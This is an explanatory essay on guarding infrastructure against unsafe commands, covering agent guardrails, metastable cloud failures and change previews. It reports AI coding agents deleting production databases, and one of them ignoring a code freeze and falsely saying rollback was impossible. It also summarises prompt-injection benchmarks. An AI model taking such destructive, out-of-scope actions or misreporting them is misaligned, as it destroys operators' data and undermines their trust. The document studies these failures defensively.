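- The label reads "staging", the usual word for a rehearsal environment, but the billing system has been writing invoices to the same volume since spring. Deleting it loses the invoices.
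- A customer has closed its account and asked the company to erase its data. The volume holds the only copy, and the database on it is still running. Deleting it is correct.

The four requests are identical. If one account sends them all, a policy engine that reads only the request must either allow all four or refuse all four.

Inspecting the volume shows whether the command is safe in some cases but not others. The customer database and the closed account's database look the same to any monitoring tool, because both are running and each is the only copy. The difference is a customer's request, which may exist only in an email.

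### What the command leaves out

The missing knowledge is of several kinds, and some are much easier to obtain than others.

Current state is the easiest to check. A platform can check whether a volume is attached to a server, and some platforms refuse to delete one that is. That protects the customer database on most days, but not while its volume is detached for maintenance.

Dependencies are harder to identify, because platforms record only some of them. A platform may record which servers have a storage volume attached now, but not that an accounting program reads the volume on the last day of each month.

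Whether a command is safe can depend on when it is run. Deleting an old copy is fine after someone has confirmed that the new one works, but reckless before that. An approval given in March may also no longer reflect what the owner wants in October.

The system often has no record of the operator's purpose. Standing instructions, such as a change freeze, don't depend on the volume and apply to every command, including harmless ones.

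### Unsafe control actions

Safety engineers have a method that treats context as part of the hazard. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts draw a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For every command, they ask how it could lead to harm in each of four ways:

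| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving a command that the situation requires | Nobody deletes the closed account's data by the legal deadline |
| Giving a command that causes harm | An agent deletes a volume while a running database stores its data there |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | An agent deletes the old volume before anyone has confirmed that the new copy is readable |
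| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | An agent that is clearing out test volumes continues into the others |

Analysts have to state the circumstances that make a command unsafe, so "the agent deletes a volume" would not be a valid entry in such an analysis. Each complete entry then becomes a requirement, for example that an agent must not delete a volume while a running database uses it. A check that can only refuse commands can't prevent harm from inaction, such as the missed deadline.

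Analysts using STPA then ask why a controller would issue the unsafe command. Often its model of the system is wrong, as when an agent relies on a wrong "staging" label. Google's reliability engineers have adopted STPA for the company's own systems. The method helps people find dangerous contexts in advance, but they still have to think of each one and need a separate way to detect it when it occurs.

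### The Replit deletion

Replit makes a coding agent that builds and runs applications. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

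Lemkin gave the agent his instructions as text, and nothing outside the agent enforced them. The database had no information about a freeze. The agent's explanations, such as its reply that it "panicked instead of thinking" (quoted by Tom's Hardware), are poor evidence of what went wrong inside it, because the model generated them after the event. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data.

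A change freeze is one of the simplest rules an operator can write. It needs one yes-or-no setting that the control plane checks before every change, plus an exception for emergency repairs. Enforcing the freeze this way would have required no judgement from the agent, as long as the agent could not change the setting.

Replit chose a broader remedy. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones, and described a "planning-only" mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. According to Replit's current documentation, the project editor uses a development database and the published application uses a separate one. This separation makes context matter less, because a destructive command from the editor affects data that the owner can tolerate losing.

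### A production database in a disposable slot

Separating production databases from disposable ones works only if each command goes to the right database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 erased a production database that the agent had supplied as a disposable one. This account is based on the developer's own report on Reddit.

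The developer had connected the agent directly to the database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The project used Prisma, which changes databases through migrations, files of commands that run in order. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that earlier versions of Prisma planned a migration by replaying all previous ones in a second, "shadow" database. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run and doesn't ask for confirmation, because its contents are supposed to be worthless.

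The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the production database's address as the shadow database, which Prisma then reset. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the reset affected all 22 tables and deleted users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma began rebuilding the structure from outdated migrations, so two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared altogether. The developer restored most of the content from backups and other copies.

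The same command would have done no harm if that field had held the address of a real shadow database. A list of forbidden commands would probably not have included this one, because it is meant for comparing. A rule rejecting any shadow address that matched a production address would have prevented the harm, but whoever wrote it would have needed to know what Prisma does with that field.

Sometimes a command does not include the address of the database it acts on. Madden cites another case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 tables dropped because a settings file pointed to the production database.

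In Prisma's announcement of its new version, Madden blames such accidents on tools more than on agents. Prisma 8 has no shadow database. Each database stores the version of its structure, each migration specifies the version it starts from, and Prisma won't run a migration when the two differ. This catches many mix-ups, but it checks only the database's structure, so a migration meant for a test database will also run on the production database if both are at the same version.

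### The gap between check and execution

A correct check can be out of date by the time the command runs. Suppose an agent sees at 10:00 that no server uses a volume, plans its next steps, and deletes the volume at 10:05. If a colleague attached it to a server at 10:03, the agent destroys data that someone has just started to use. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

A common defence against acting on out-of-date information is to give every record a version number that rises with each change. A write succeeds only if the number is still the one the agent read. Kubernetes and many databases offer this check, but it blocks a write after any change to the record, even one that doesn't affect whether the write is safe.

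*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The experiment covers sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job, granting a role and deleting an unused file. One operation makes a stored data snapshot the official one, which is safe only if the snapshot has passed validation. The agent reads a valid snapshot at version 17, and another program then raises it to version 18. In one variant that program only updates an audit field, and in the other it records that validation has failed.

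The researchers ran each operation on a real PostgreSQL database and had the other program act at the worst moment, between the check and the write.

| Guard | When the write goes ahead | Harmless changes that blocked it | Unsafe writes, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 0% | 45.5% |
| Separate check | If the check passed, a moment earlier | 0% | 45.5% |
| Global counter | If nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
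| Version number | If this record has not changed | 80% | 0% |
| Explicit conditions | If the facts the action depends on still hold | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than no check when the change always came just after it. When changes arrived at random, at most 0.2% of its writes were unsafe, because the gap between its check and its write was so short. Up to 66% of unguarded writes were unsafe when sixteen programs were making changes and agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing, though real agents can take minutes.

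The 80% depends on the researchers' choice of harmless changes, so it does not predict the rate in a real company. In the runs with sixteen programs and random timing, the version check unnecessarily blocked between 4.8% and 45.5% of all attempts, and this rate rose with the share of changes that were harmless.

Explicit conditions protect only against the dangers that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues tested five unlisted dangers, and the conditions failed to detect any of them in any trial. One was deleting an "orphan", a file that nothing refers to, just after another program had begun to refer to it. The new reference was in a different table, so the file's own record and version number did not change, and the version check and the global counter also failed to detect the danger.

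Adding the condition "no reference exists" stopped the deletion when the reference was already in place. It failed when the two operations overlapped, because the deletion could check the table before the new reference became visible. When both programs locked the file's record before doing anything else, none of 100 overlapping trials ended badly.

The lock works only if every program that can create a dependency uses it. One team can arrange that inside one database. But in the "staging" example, the billing system's developers would have had to register their use of the volume somewhere the deleting agent also checked, and nobody has enough control over every program in a company to ensure that.

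The study also shows that a guard should not rely on the agent for its facts. When the models supplied the version number themselves, some gave a different number from the one they had read, and 4.9% of the replayed decisions led to unsafe writes. The figure fell to zero when the surrounding software stored the number. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may copy numbers more reliably.

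The wording of a refusal also affected whether the models retried. When any retry after a block was unsafe, they retried 48.2% of the time if the message mentioned only a version change and possibly outdated data, and 1.6% of the time if it named the failed condition and the current value.

### Requiring an approval

Another way to supply context is to require that somebody has approved the action. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules of this kind. The rule for deletions is

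□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*)),

where □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". In words, any destructive action *a* must follow an approval of it. The other four rules cover switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing devices or settings.

One test of the rules used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, payments and travel bookings while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. On runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, the rules fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they fired in 79.2% of the harmless runs.

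An AgentDojo user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. The rule "no risky action without approval" therefore blocks every risky action, though its logic is not at fault. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must ask users before changing anything, explicit permission came before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations. Rules of this kind need a workflow that produces approvals.

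Past activity can sometimes substitute for an approval. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three steps: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, while in the other it goes to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. A rule that flagged only payments to unknown accounts fired in 24% of the harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for a rule that flagged every payment. However, it caught 70.0% of the successful attacks, compared with 79.2% for the broader rule.

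These percentages are based on only 25 harmless runs, although the pattern held when the researchers pooled runs from many models. They also replayed recordings, so the results show when a rule would have fired, but not whether an agent could still have finished its task another way. The remaining false alarms suggest that history can't always separate legitimate actions from harmful ones, because a genuine first payment to a new supplier also involves an unknown account.

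Approvals can also expire. Using logs created for the test, the researchers showed that one rule could accept a data export 12 hours after the owner consented and reject the same export after 48 hours. Such a rule needs timestamps, and none of the three attack benchmarks they examined recorded them.

### Testing a stated intent

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that agents state what they want to achieve instead of sending commands. Separate software then gathers the relevant context, such as which systems depend on the resource and how much traffic it carries. Rules written in Cedar approve the proposal, reject it or pass it to a person. If they approve it, the agent receives a temporary credential that permits only the approved action on that resource.

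One of the rules forbids an agent from updating a record if the record's human owner changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score, a measure of its past reliability, is below 0.8. Once an hour has passed since the owner's change, the rule no longer forbids the same update.

He and Yu tested the design on two simulated outages. In one, an agent proposed to terminate a server that it believed was unused but that other systems depended on. In the other, an agent proposed to shrink a group of servers during peak traffic. The system rejected both proposals before anything changed. These tests show that the system can work, but not how well it would work in a real company, because He and Yu designed both the scenarios and the system and do not report how often it rejects harmless proposals.

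Stating an intent is useful because software can then test the agent's belief. If an agent asks to "delete this server because nothing uses it," software can check that reason against the record of dependencies, which it can't do for "delete this server" alone. But the agent writes the statement, and it may be wrong about what the operator wants. He and Yu assume that attackers will sometimes take over an agent's reasoning, and rely on the narrow credential to limit the damage.

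The software could also miss a dependency that appears while the credential is valid, because it reads the dependencies before issuing the credential. He and Yu acknowledge that people still have to write the policies by hand.

### How much context fits into a rule

Much of the context can be written into rules. A change freeze or an expiry date can be enforced as a rule once someone moves it from a chat message into the control plane. A rule can also depend on current state, if the control plane checks that state at the moment of the change. Rules can account for dependencies only if someone has recorded them, and most companies have recorded few of theirs. A rule that treats "no recorded dependency" as "no dependency" will eventually allow something important to be deleted.

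A rule can't determine a command's purpose from the infrastructure alone, because it can be right to delete one database and wrong to delete an identical one. The rule can only require evidence of purpose from a person, such as an approval that names vol-7f3, gives the customer's erasure request as the reason and expires after a day. This would allow the deletion of the closed account's data while protecting the live customer database. The rule can check that the approval exists and matches the command, but the person who gives the approval must judge whether the deletion is right.

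The approver needs the facts as much as the agent does. Someone who sees only the command and the label "staging" would probably allow it, and so delete the invoices.

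## Why do systems fail when every part is within its limits?

Someone who approves a change usually checks the component it affects. But in some of the longest cloud outages, every component was following its own rules and most were well within their limits. The failure came from how the components interacted.

### A retry storm

Overload is the best-studied example. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) draws on years of experience with very large systems to describe metastable failures, which are slowdowns that continue after their cause is gone. One of its examples involves a web application and a database, and The Coder Cafe's *Metastable Failures* works through it.

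A database can answer 300 queries a second and receives 280 from an application. If the application gets no answer within a second, it sends the query again. Then the network between them stalls for ten seconds, and when it recovers, all the waiting queries arrive together.

About 2,800 queries are waiting by then, not counting repeats, and the database needs more than nine seconds to answer them. Each new query joins the back of the queue and waits longer than a second, so the application sends it again. The database now receives 560 queries a second, and its queue keeps growing. The network works, users are asking for no more than before, and the database is running at full speed, but its answers arrive after the application has stopped waiting for them. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) calls this kind of state "Up, but down." Without retries, the database would have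 cleared the backlog in under two and a half minutes, using its spare capacity of 20 queries a second.

This database is certain to recover from a network stall only if it can handle its normal load with every query sent twice, which means a normal load below 150. Its normal load was 280, far above that limit. But the load was within the obvious envelope, "load below 300", until the network stalled, so the database's own measurements showed a margin of 20.

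The number 150 doesn't appear in those measurements because it depends on a retry rule in the application's code. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a general formula. If *C* is the normal capacity, *w*₁ the largest factor by which the load can multiply and *w*₂ the largest factor by which capacity can shrink, the system always recovers when its normal load is below

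*C* / (*w*₁ × *w*₂).

For the database, where only the load multiplies, the limit falls quickly as the application retries more often:

| Retries allowed per query | Largest multiple of the load | Safe limit (queries a second) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 150 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 |
| 5 | 6 | 50 |
| No limit | Unbounded | 0 |

Retries also multiply along a chain of services. A request might pass through three services, each run by a different team, on its way to the database. If each service retries once, a single request can become eight queries, and the limit falls to about 37.

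### Why operators run vulnerable systems

Huang and colleagues, like Bronson and colleagues, distinguish three states. A stable system has a low enough load to recover from any temporary overload. A vulnerable system handles its load well but may not recover if something overloads it. A system in the metastable failure state stays overloaded because of a feedback loop, such as retries.

Operators run vulnerable systems on purpose because those systems are much cheaper. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. It may then time out on nearly every request, and the cache can't refill because almost no answers reach it. Avoiding this vulnerability would mean buying roughly ten times as much database capacity,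 nearly all of which would normally sit idle.

The usual measurements can also improve when a change makes a system more vulnerable. Brooker points out that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that reviews that rate weekly will think the service has improved, even though the change turns small outages into long ones. SLOs have the same defect, since extra retries save error budget on ordinary days. An infrastructure agent instructed to reduce errors would have good reason to add retries.

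A system can be more or less vulnerable. In the database example, a half-second stall would do no harm, because the database would clear the resulting 140 queries before any of them had waited a second. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a system recovers if, during the overload, its load multiplies by less than the ratio of normal capacity to normal load. That ratio is 1.5 at 200 queries a second but only 1.07 at 280, which leaves almost no room for the load to grow.

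### Metastable failures in public incident reports

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies and found 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations. At least four of Amazon's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable failures.

The incidents lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days, most commonly four to ten hours. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. About 45% began with engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change, or with unnoticed bugs, and about 35% involved a sudden rise in load. 45% of the incidents had more than one trigger.

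Companies publish reports mainly about severe incidents, and the researchers often had to judge from incomplete descriptions whether a failure was metastable. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often mild cases occur, but they show that metastable failures cause a substantial share of the worst outages.

The Twitter case had a different feedback loop. Programs in some languages regularly pause to free memory they no longer need, a process called garbage collection. During a test at peak load, requests queued up and filled the memory. The program then spent more time on garbage collection and less on requests, so the queue grew further. Engineers had to cut the load several times before the success rate stopped falling.

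Such a failure continues after the trigger is fixed. An automatic rollback like ARBITER's would restore the previous version of a program but leave the retry storm running. Operators usually have to reduce the load, restart machines to empty their queues, or add capacity. The fallback has to be strong enough to break the feedback loop, and Huang and colleagues note that engineers who don't understand the loop can't easily tell how much load to remove.

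One cluster in the survey had been running at 10% to 30% of its capacity. Despite a severe overload and many retries, it recovered on its own once the trigger was gone.

### Predicting a collapse

The formula needs the largest possible amplification, which is easy to calculate for a retry rule but hard for garbage collection. It is also pessimistic because it assumes this worst case for every trigger. Researchers have since built more detailed models.

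*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, 2025) combines four ways of studying a service. The fastest is a continuous-time Markov chain, a mathematical model that moves randomly between states at known average rates. Each state consists of two numbers, the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting for a retry. A program uses the model to draw, in milliseconds, a map of arrows showing how these numbers are most likely to change next. Analysing the model takes seconds, simulating individual requests takes minutes, and running a dummy service on real machines takes hours. Stress tests of the real service come last because they need the most resources.

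In one simulation, a server can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times, and the queue holds up to 150 requests. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then falls back to five. The service does not recover in the remaining half hour, even though its normal load is only half its capacity. It does recover if the queue holds only 35 requests.

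A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, by which time its client has long since given up, while a request at the back of a queue of 35 waits 3.5 seconds. However, a server with the shorter queue turns away more requests during a burst.

Huang and colleagues' formula would limit this server to fewer than two requests a second, since five retries can multiply the load by six. In the simulation, a server with a short queue survived this burst at five requests a second. A detailed model can therefore permit about three times as much traffic, but a test of one burst is much weaker than a guarantee against all of them.

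Isaacs and colleagues say that the models have little practical value until tests on the real service confirm them. After the burst, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher in the dummy service than in the simulation, and they had not yet found out why. The method applies to services that queue requests and answer them, a common design for control planes. The team had simulated up to three interdependent services. They leave gossip systems, in which machines spread information through their neighbours, for later work.

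A single queue without retries is either stable or unstable, so classical queueing theory does little to explain these failures. If requests arrive more slowly than the server answers them, a full queue empties in a time proportional to its length. Retries add a third possibility, metastability. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) defines a metastable system as one with two or more "almost invariant" sets of states. The system quickly enters one of these sets and then stays there for a very long time. An engineer would call one set healthy and the other collapsed. The healthy set is not a safe envelope in the strict sense, because a system can leave it by chance, but the model gives the probability of leaving.

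The model also predicts recovery times. Suppose a server handles ten requests a second, receives 9.5, and has clients that wait nine seconds and retry three times. After a 200-second burst, its queue is still full ten minutes later. The expected recovery time rises sharply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests. If operators limit arrivals to eight a second, the queue empties quickly. The model can therefore show operators how much load to remove, which engineers usually don't know during an outage. Its predictions are accurate only after calibration against simulated runs, and the longest calculations take a few hours.

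### Feedback without overload

Some systems get stuck without being overloaded. To include these cases, *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general model, in which tokens representing units of work move between queues in rounds. The model's only memory is the number of tokens in each queue. A state is metastable if some finite sequence of inputs leads to it and the system's output can then differ forever from that of a fresh copy given the same inputs from then on.

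In one retry example, a server handles three requests a round, and clients start resending when more than four requests are waiting. After a single burst of ten requests, the server answers three each round, but three resent requests replace them, so the queue never empties, even if clients send no new requests.

Two copies of a system that receive the same inputs can keep behaving differently only if some quantity in the system depends, directly or through others, on its own earlier value. Without such a cycle, the output depends only on the last few inputs, so the copies soon behave identically. A cycle alone is not enough, because a plain queue's length depends on its previous length and the queue still empties.

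Farahbakhsh and colleagues also give a procedure that finds every metastable state in a model. It runs two copies of the model, one from the normal starting state and one from the suspected state, and searches for inputs that keep the two in different states forever. The retry example has at most 176 states, so the search is easy, but a model with ten queues that each hold up to 999 tokens has 10³⁰ states. They call their examples toys and leave open how to build such a model for a real data centre.

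*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, explains how components can cause a failure together when their actions are each meant to restore order. In a retry storm, the client resends a request to make sure it gets an answer, and the server works through its queue. Each would succeed alone, but the client's retries lengthen the server's queue, and the resulting delay causes more retries. The paper calls such a cycle a metastable fault. It becomes a failure when the order in which the components do their work favours the harmful steps over the helpful ones.

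This suggests cheaper remedies than spare capacity. In the paper's retry model, the failure disappears if the client waits longer after each attempt, and it can also disappear if the server answers original requests before retries.

The researchers also had access to an internal report from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. The platform's cluster manager, the program that keeps enough servers active, had begun to oscillate, and the number of active servers kept changing. The researchers designed a new cluster manager and proved, without needing to find the faulty cycle first, that it returns to normal after any shock of a stated kind. The proof covers only those shocks and the researchers' model, and they describe the method as a modest first step.

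### When two correct systems disagree

In other failures, each system meets its own specification, but the two specifications are incompatible. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) calls these cross-system interaction failures. It examined 55 incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and attributed 11 of the incidents to this cause. Those 11 lasted between ten minutes and 19 hours.

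In one Google incident, a monitoring program that someone had deregistered reported a usage of 0 for the company's User-ID system. A second program, which sets quotas, used the 0 as the expected load and cut the User-ID system's resources. The outage spread to YouTube and Gmail. A minimum quota might have prevented it, but not one based on measured usage, because the measurement was wrong.

Public reports seldom describe such disagreements in detail, so Tang and colleagues also studied 120 cases from seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They sorted the cases by what the systems were doing:

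- In 61 cases, the systems disagreed about data. HDFS, which stores files, gives compressed files a size of −1, and the data-processing program Spark stopped because it expected sizes of zero or more.
- In 39 cases, they disagreed about configuration or monitoring. Often one system silently ignored or overwrote a setting meant for the other.
- In 20 cases, they disagreed about coordination. Flink, another data-processing program, asked the resource manager YARN for containers to run in and repeated the request every half second. YARN needed longer than that for large requests, and Flink added the unanswered ones to each new request until it had asked for more than 4,000.

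Most of the failures (89 of 120) caused crashes or similarly visible stoppages, so testing the connection between the systems would have revealed them. Such tests are rare, and only 6% of Spark's integration tests involved the other systems it depends on.

Tang and colleagues built a tool that passed data between Spark and Hive, a system that stores data in tables, and exposed 15 new discrepancies. Developers acknowledged nine. Both products were mature and companies had used them together for years, so there are probably many more discrepancies between untested pairs of systems.

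### Assembling a cycle from small tests

A test finds a feedback loop only if it satisfies every condition for the loop at once. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with an Amazon outage of 30 July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a manager program restarted some servers and moved their shards (portions of the data) to others. A bug in the load balancer put all the shards with little traffic on a few servers. Each server's status report listed all its shards, so the reports from these servers became so large that they arrived late. The manager classified the servers as unhealthy, removed them and moved their shards to other servers, whose reports then became too large as well.

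The loop requires many low-traffic shards and servers that each hold a great many shards. A test suite may include tests with either condition but none with both. CSnake runs the existing tests separately, injects one fault in each, and compares the result with a fault-free run of the same test to find which further faults the injected one caused. If losing a server causes a lopsided redistribution in one test, and a lopsided redistribution causes the loss of a server in another, CSnake joins the two into a cycle.

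The joined steps might need contradictory conditions, so CSnake checks whether the program took a similar path to the shared fault in both tests. This check is approximate. In the latest versions of five open-source systems, CSnake found 15 bugs that can produce self-sustaining failures. The systems' developers had confirmed five and fixed two. CSnake needs the source code and a good set of tests, so Qian and colleagues could not try it on Amazon's system. However, one of the bugs, in the database HBase, resembles the Amazon failure.

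### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a brief race condition between two automatic programs took down Amazon's DynamoDB database in the Northern Virginia region. The resulting disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The account below comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), and all times are Pacific.

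Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. Amazon keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, and software updates them constantly. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic for each of DynamoDB's names. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently in separate groups of data centres, so that one can fail without stopping updates. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

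The failure happened in this order:

1. One Enactor checked its plan and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up on several names.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one.
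5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the main name disappeared.

Every local check had passed. The first Enactor's plan was newer when it checked, and the plan that the clean-up deleted was many generations out of date. But the first check was out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it, like an agent's check that a storage volume is unattached when a colleague attaches it a few minutes later. The missing invariant was that no program may delete a plan that is in use. A model checker could find a violation of it in a small model of the two Enactors, if the model included the clean-up and let an Enactor pause for any length of time.

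The empty record appeared at 11:48 p.m. and left the automation in an inconsistent state. No Enactor could apply a later plan, so engineers had to repair the state by hand. They had traced the outage to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

By then a second failure had begun. EC2, Amazon's virtual server service, uses a manager program that holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. Servers already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB recovered, the manager had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

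AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the overload continued after its trigger was gone. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All leases were back by 5:28.

The backlog then moved to another program, which sends network settings to new servers and did not catch up until 10:36. New servers therefore went into service before their network connections worked. They failed the load balancers' health checks, passed once the settings arrived, and sometimes failed again, so the software kept removing working capacity and putting it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, which led the software to take whole groups of load-balancing machines out of use. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic removal, and connection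 errors stopped. Almost everything was normal by 2:20 p.m.

The support website had a smaller problem of the kind Tang and colleagues describe. Its designers had built it to bypass the account data subsystem if that subsystem failed to respond. During the outage, the subsystem responded with invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate customers.

Amazon turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. Its other measures include a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove, limits on incoming work based on queue length, and a test suite for the lease manager's recovery.

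### Could anyone compute a global envelope?

An engineer can already compute an envelope for one service with known retry rules, most simply with the formula of Huang and colleagues. The formula limits the database in the first example to half its capacity with one retry, and to a third with two. To guarantee that the service with the cache could survive losing the whole cache, its operators would have to limit traffic to a tenth of the present level. Few companies would accept such limits to prevent an outage that might come once in several years.

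Fewer retries, shorter queues and priority for original requests over retries enlarge the safe operating envelope without new machines, though users then see more small errors. Brooker doubts that every system can use these remedies. Many have no clear order of priority among their requests, or have one that the business would not accept, and special rules that apply only during overload are hard to reason about.

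The teams that run a chain of services need an agreement, such as a rule that every client retries at most once. Each team could then calculate its service's limit from the service's position in the chain, much as each of Azure's routers meets a contract that guarantees a property of the whole network. But teams can't make a similar agreement about garbage collection, or about how two systems will interpret the number 0.

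Nobody can yet compute the envelope for a whole cloud platform. The models cover about three services at a time, while the October 2025 outage spread from a DNS program to a database, a lease manager, a network program and a health checker. Even an accurate model would go out of date whenever someone changed a timeout or added a dependency.

Grid operators don't compute every dangerous combination either, and rely on their list of secured events. A cloud operator could likewise list triggers, such as the loss of a cache or a three-hour DynamoDB outage, and test whether each service recovers without help. Amazon's new test suite for the lease manager is a step in that direction. The list would have to include combinations of triggers, because nearly half the failures in the survey by Huang and colleagues had more than one. Operators would also have to repeat the tests as the system changed.

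The check can be very fast for changes to a single modelled service. The arrow maps of Isaacs and colleagues take milliseconds to draw, and a similar calculation could run before a control plane accepts a new retry count or queue length from an engineer or an agent.

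## Can the effect of a change be predicted before it is made?

Most changes don't involve a retry count or a queue length, and nobody has a mathematical model of a whole platform to test them on. Operators instead use previews, the closest thing software infrastructure has to an envelope's forecast. Each kind of preview computes only some of a change's effects, without making the change.

### What a Terraform plan compares

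Terraform builds resources from a written description. *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, by HashiCorp, the company that makes the tool, explains that Terraform keeps a record linking each resource in the description to a real object in the cloud. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform first reads the real objects and updates the record, then compares the record with the description and lists the actions that would remove the differences.

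Suppose the description and the record both show a group of three servers, but an engineer raised the number to five by hand on a busy evening. Terraform finds five servers and proposes to remove two. Planning is faster with an option that skips reading the real objects, but here Terraform would compare three with three and report no changes.

Some values don't exist until Terraform makes the change. A cloud provider assigns a new server's address when it creates the server, so the plan shows "(known after apply)" instead. According to Mintlify's *execution plans*, Terraform's plug-ins for each cloud mark such values as unknown. The plug-ins also identify settings that can't change on an existing resource. If the description changes one of these, Terraform plans to destroy the resource and create a new one.

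A user ran into this on HashiCorp's forum, in *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*. The user wanted to encrypt an existing database and added one line to its description, `storage_encrypted = true`. The plan for a change like this looks roughly as follows:

```
  # aws_db_instance.postgres must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "postgres" {
      ~ address           = "shop-db.example.com" -> (known after apply)
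      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (40 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The sign `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the database and then create a new one, which will be encrypted and empty. If the description also sets `skip_final_snapshot` to true, Amazon doesn't take a last copy of the old data. The preview let the user see the problem and ask for help, but the crucial words are a comment at the end of one line, and a real plan may run to hundreds of lines.

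Unknown values can also cause Terraform to plan a replacement. Suppose the database's username comes from a password store, and somebody adds a label to the stored password. Terraform may not be able to read the username until it applies that change. Since a new username would require a new database, Terraform plans to replace the database even if the username stays the same.

A Terraform plan can also make a destructive change look mild. If an agent reduces how long Amazon keeps a database's automatic backups from seven days to zero, the plan shows one resource to change and none to destroy. When the plan is applied, Amazon deletes the existing automatic backups, which the plan doesn't list because Terraform doesn't track them as resources.

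### What a Kubernetes dry run leaves out

Kubernetes can preview a request with a server-side dry run. The API server fills in default values, runs the same checks as it would for a real request, including admission control, and returns the finished object without storing it. An operator learns whether the server would accept the request and what it would store.

Most of the work in Kubernetes happens after an object is stored, when controllers react to it. A dry run stores nothing, so no controller reacts. If an agent previews a program that needs more memory than any machine has, the dry run succeeds, but after the real request the program's pods would wait indefinitely for a machine. A dry run of deleting a namespace returns a single line with the namespace's name, but after a real deletion a controller would delete everything inside the namespace, including the claims on storage and,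 under a common setting, the disks that hold the data.

A dry run needs the same permissions as the real change, so an agent that can preview a deletion can also carry it out. But the API server marks dry runs in the document it sends to a policy engine, so an operator can write a rule that lets the agent's account delete objects only in a dry run.

### Running the real router software

Network emulation goes further because it runs the software that would react to the change. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes Microsoft's emulator, which runs the router manufacturers' own software in containers and virtual machines, connects them in the same layout as the real network, and loads the real configurations. Engineers can then make a planned change on the copy and watch what happens.

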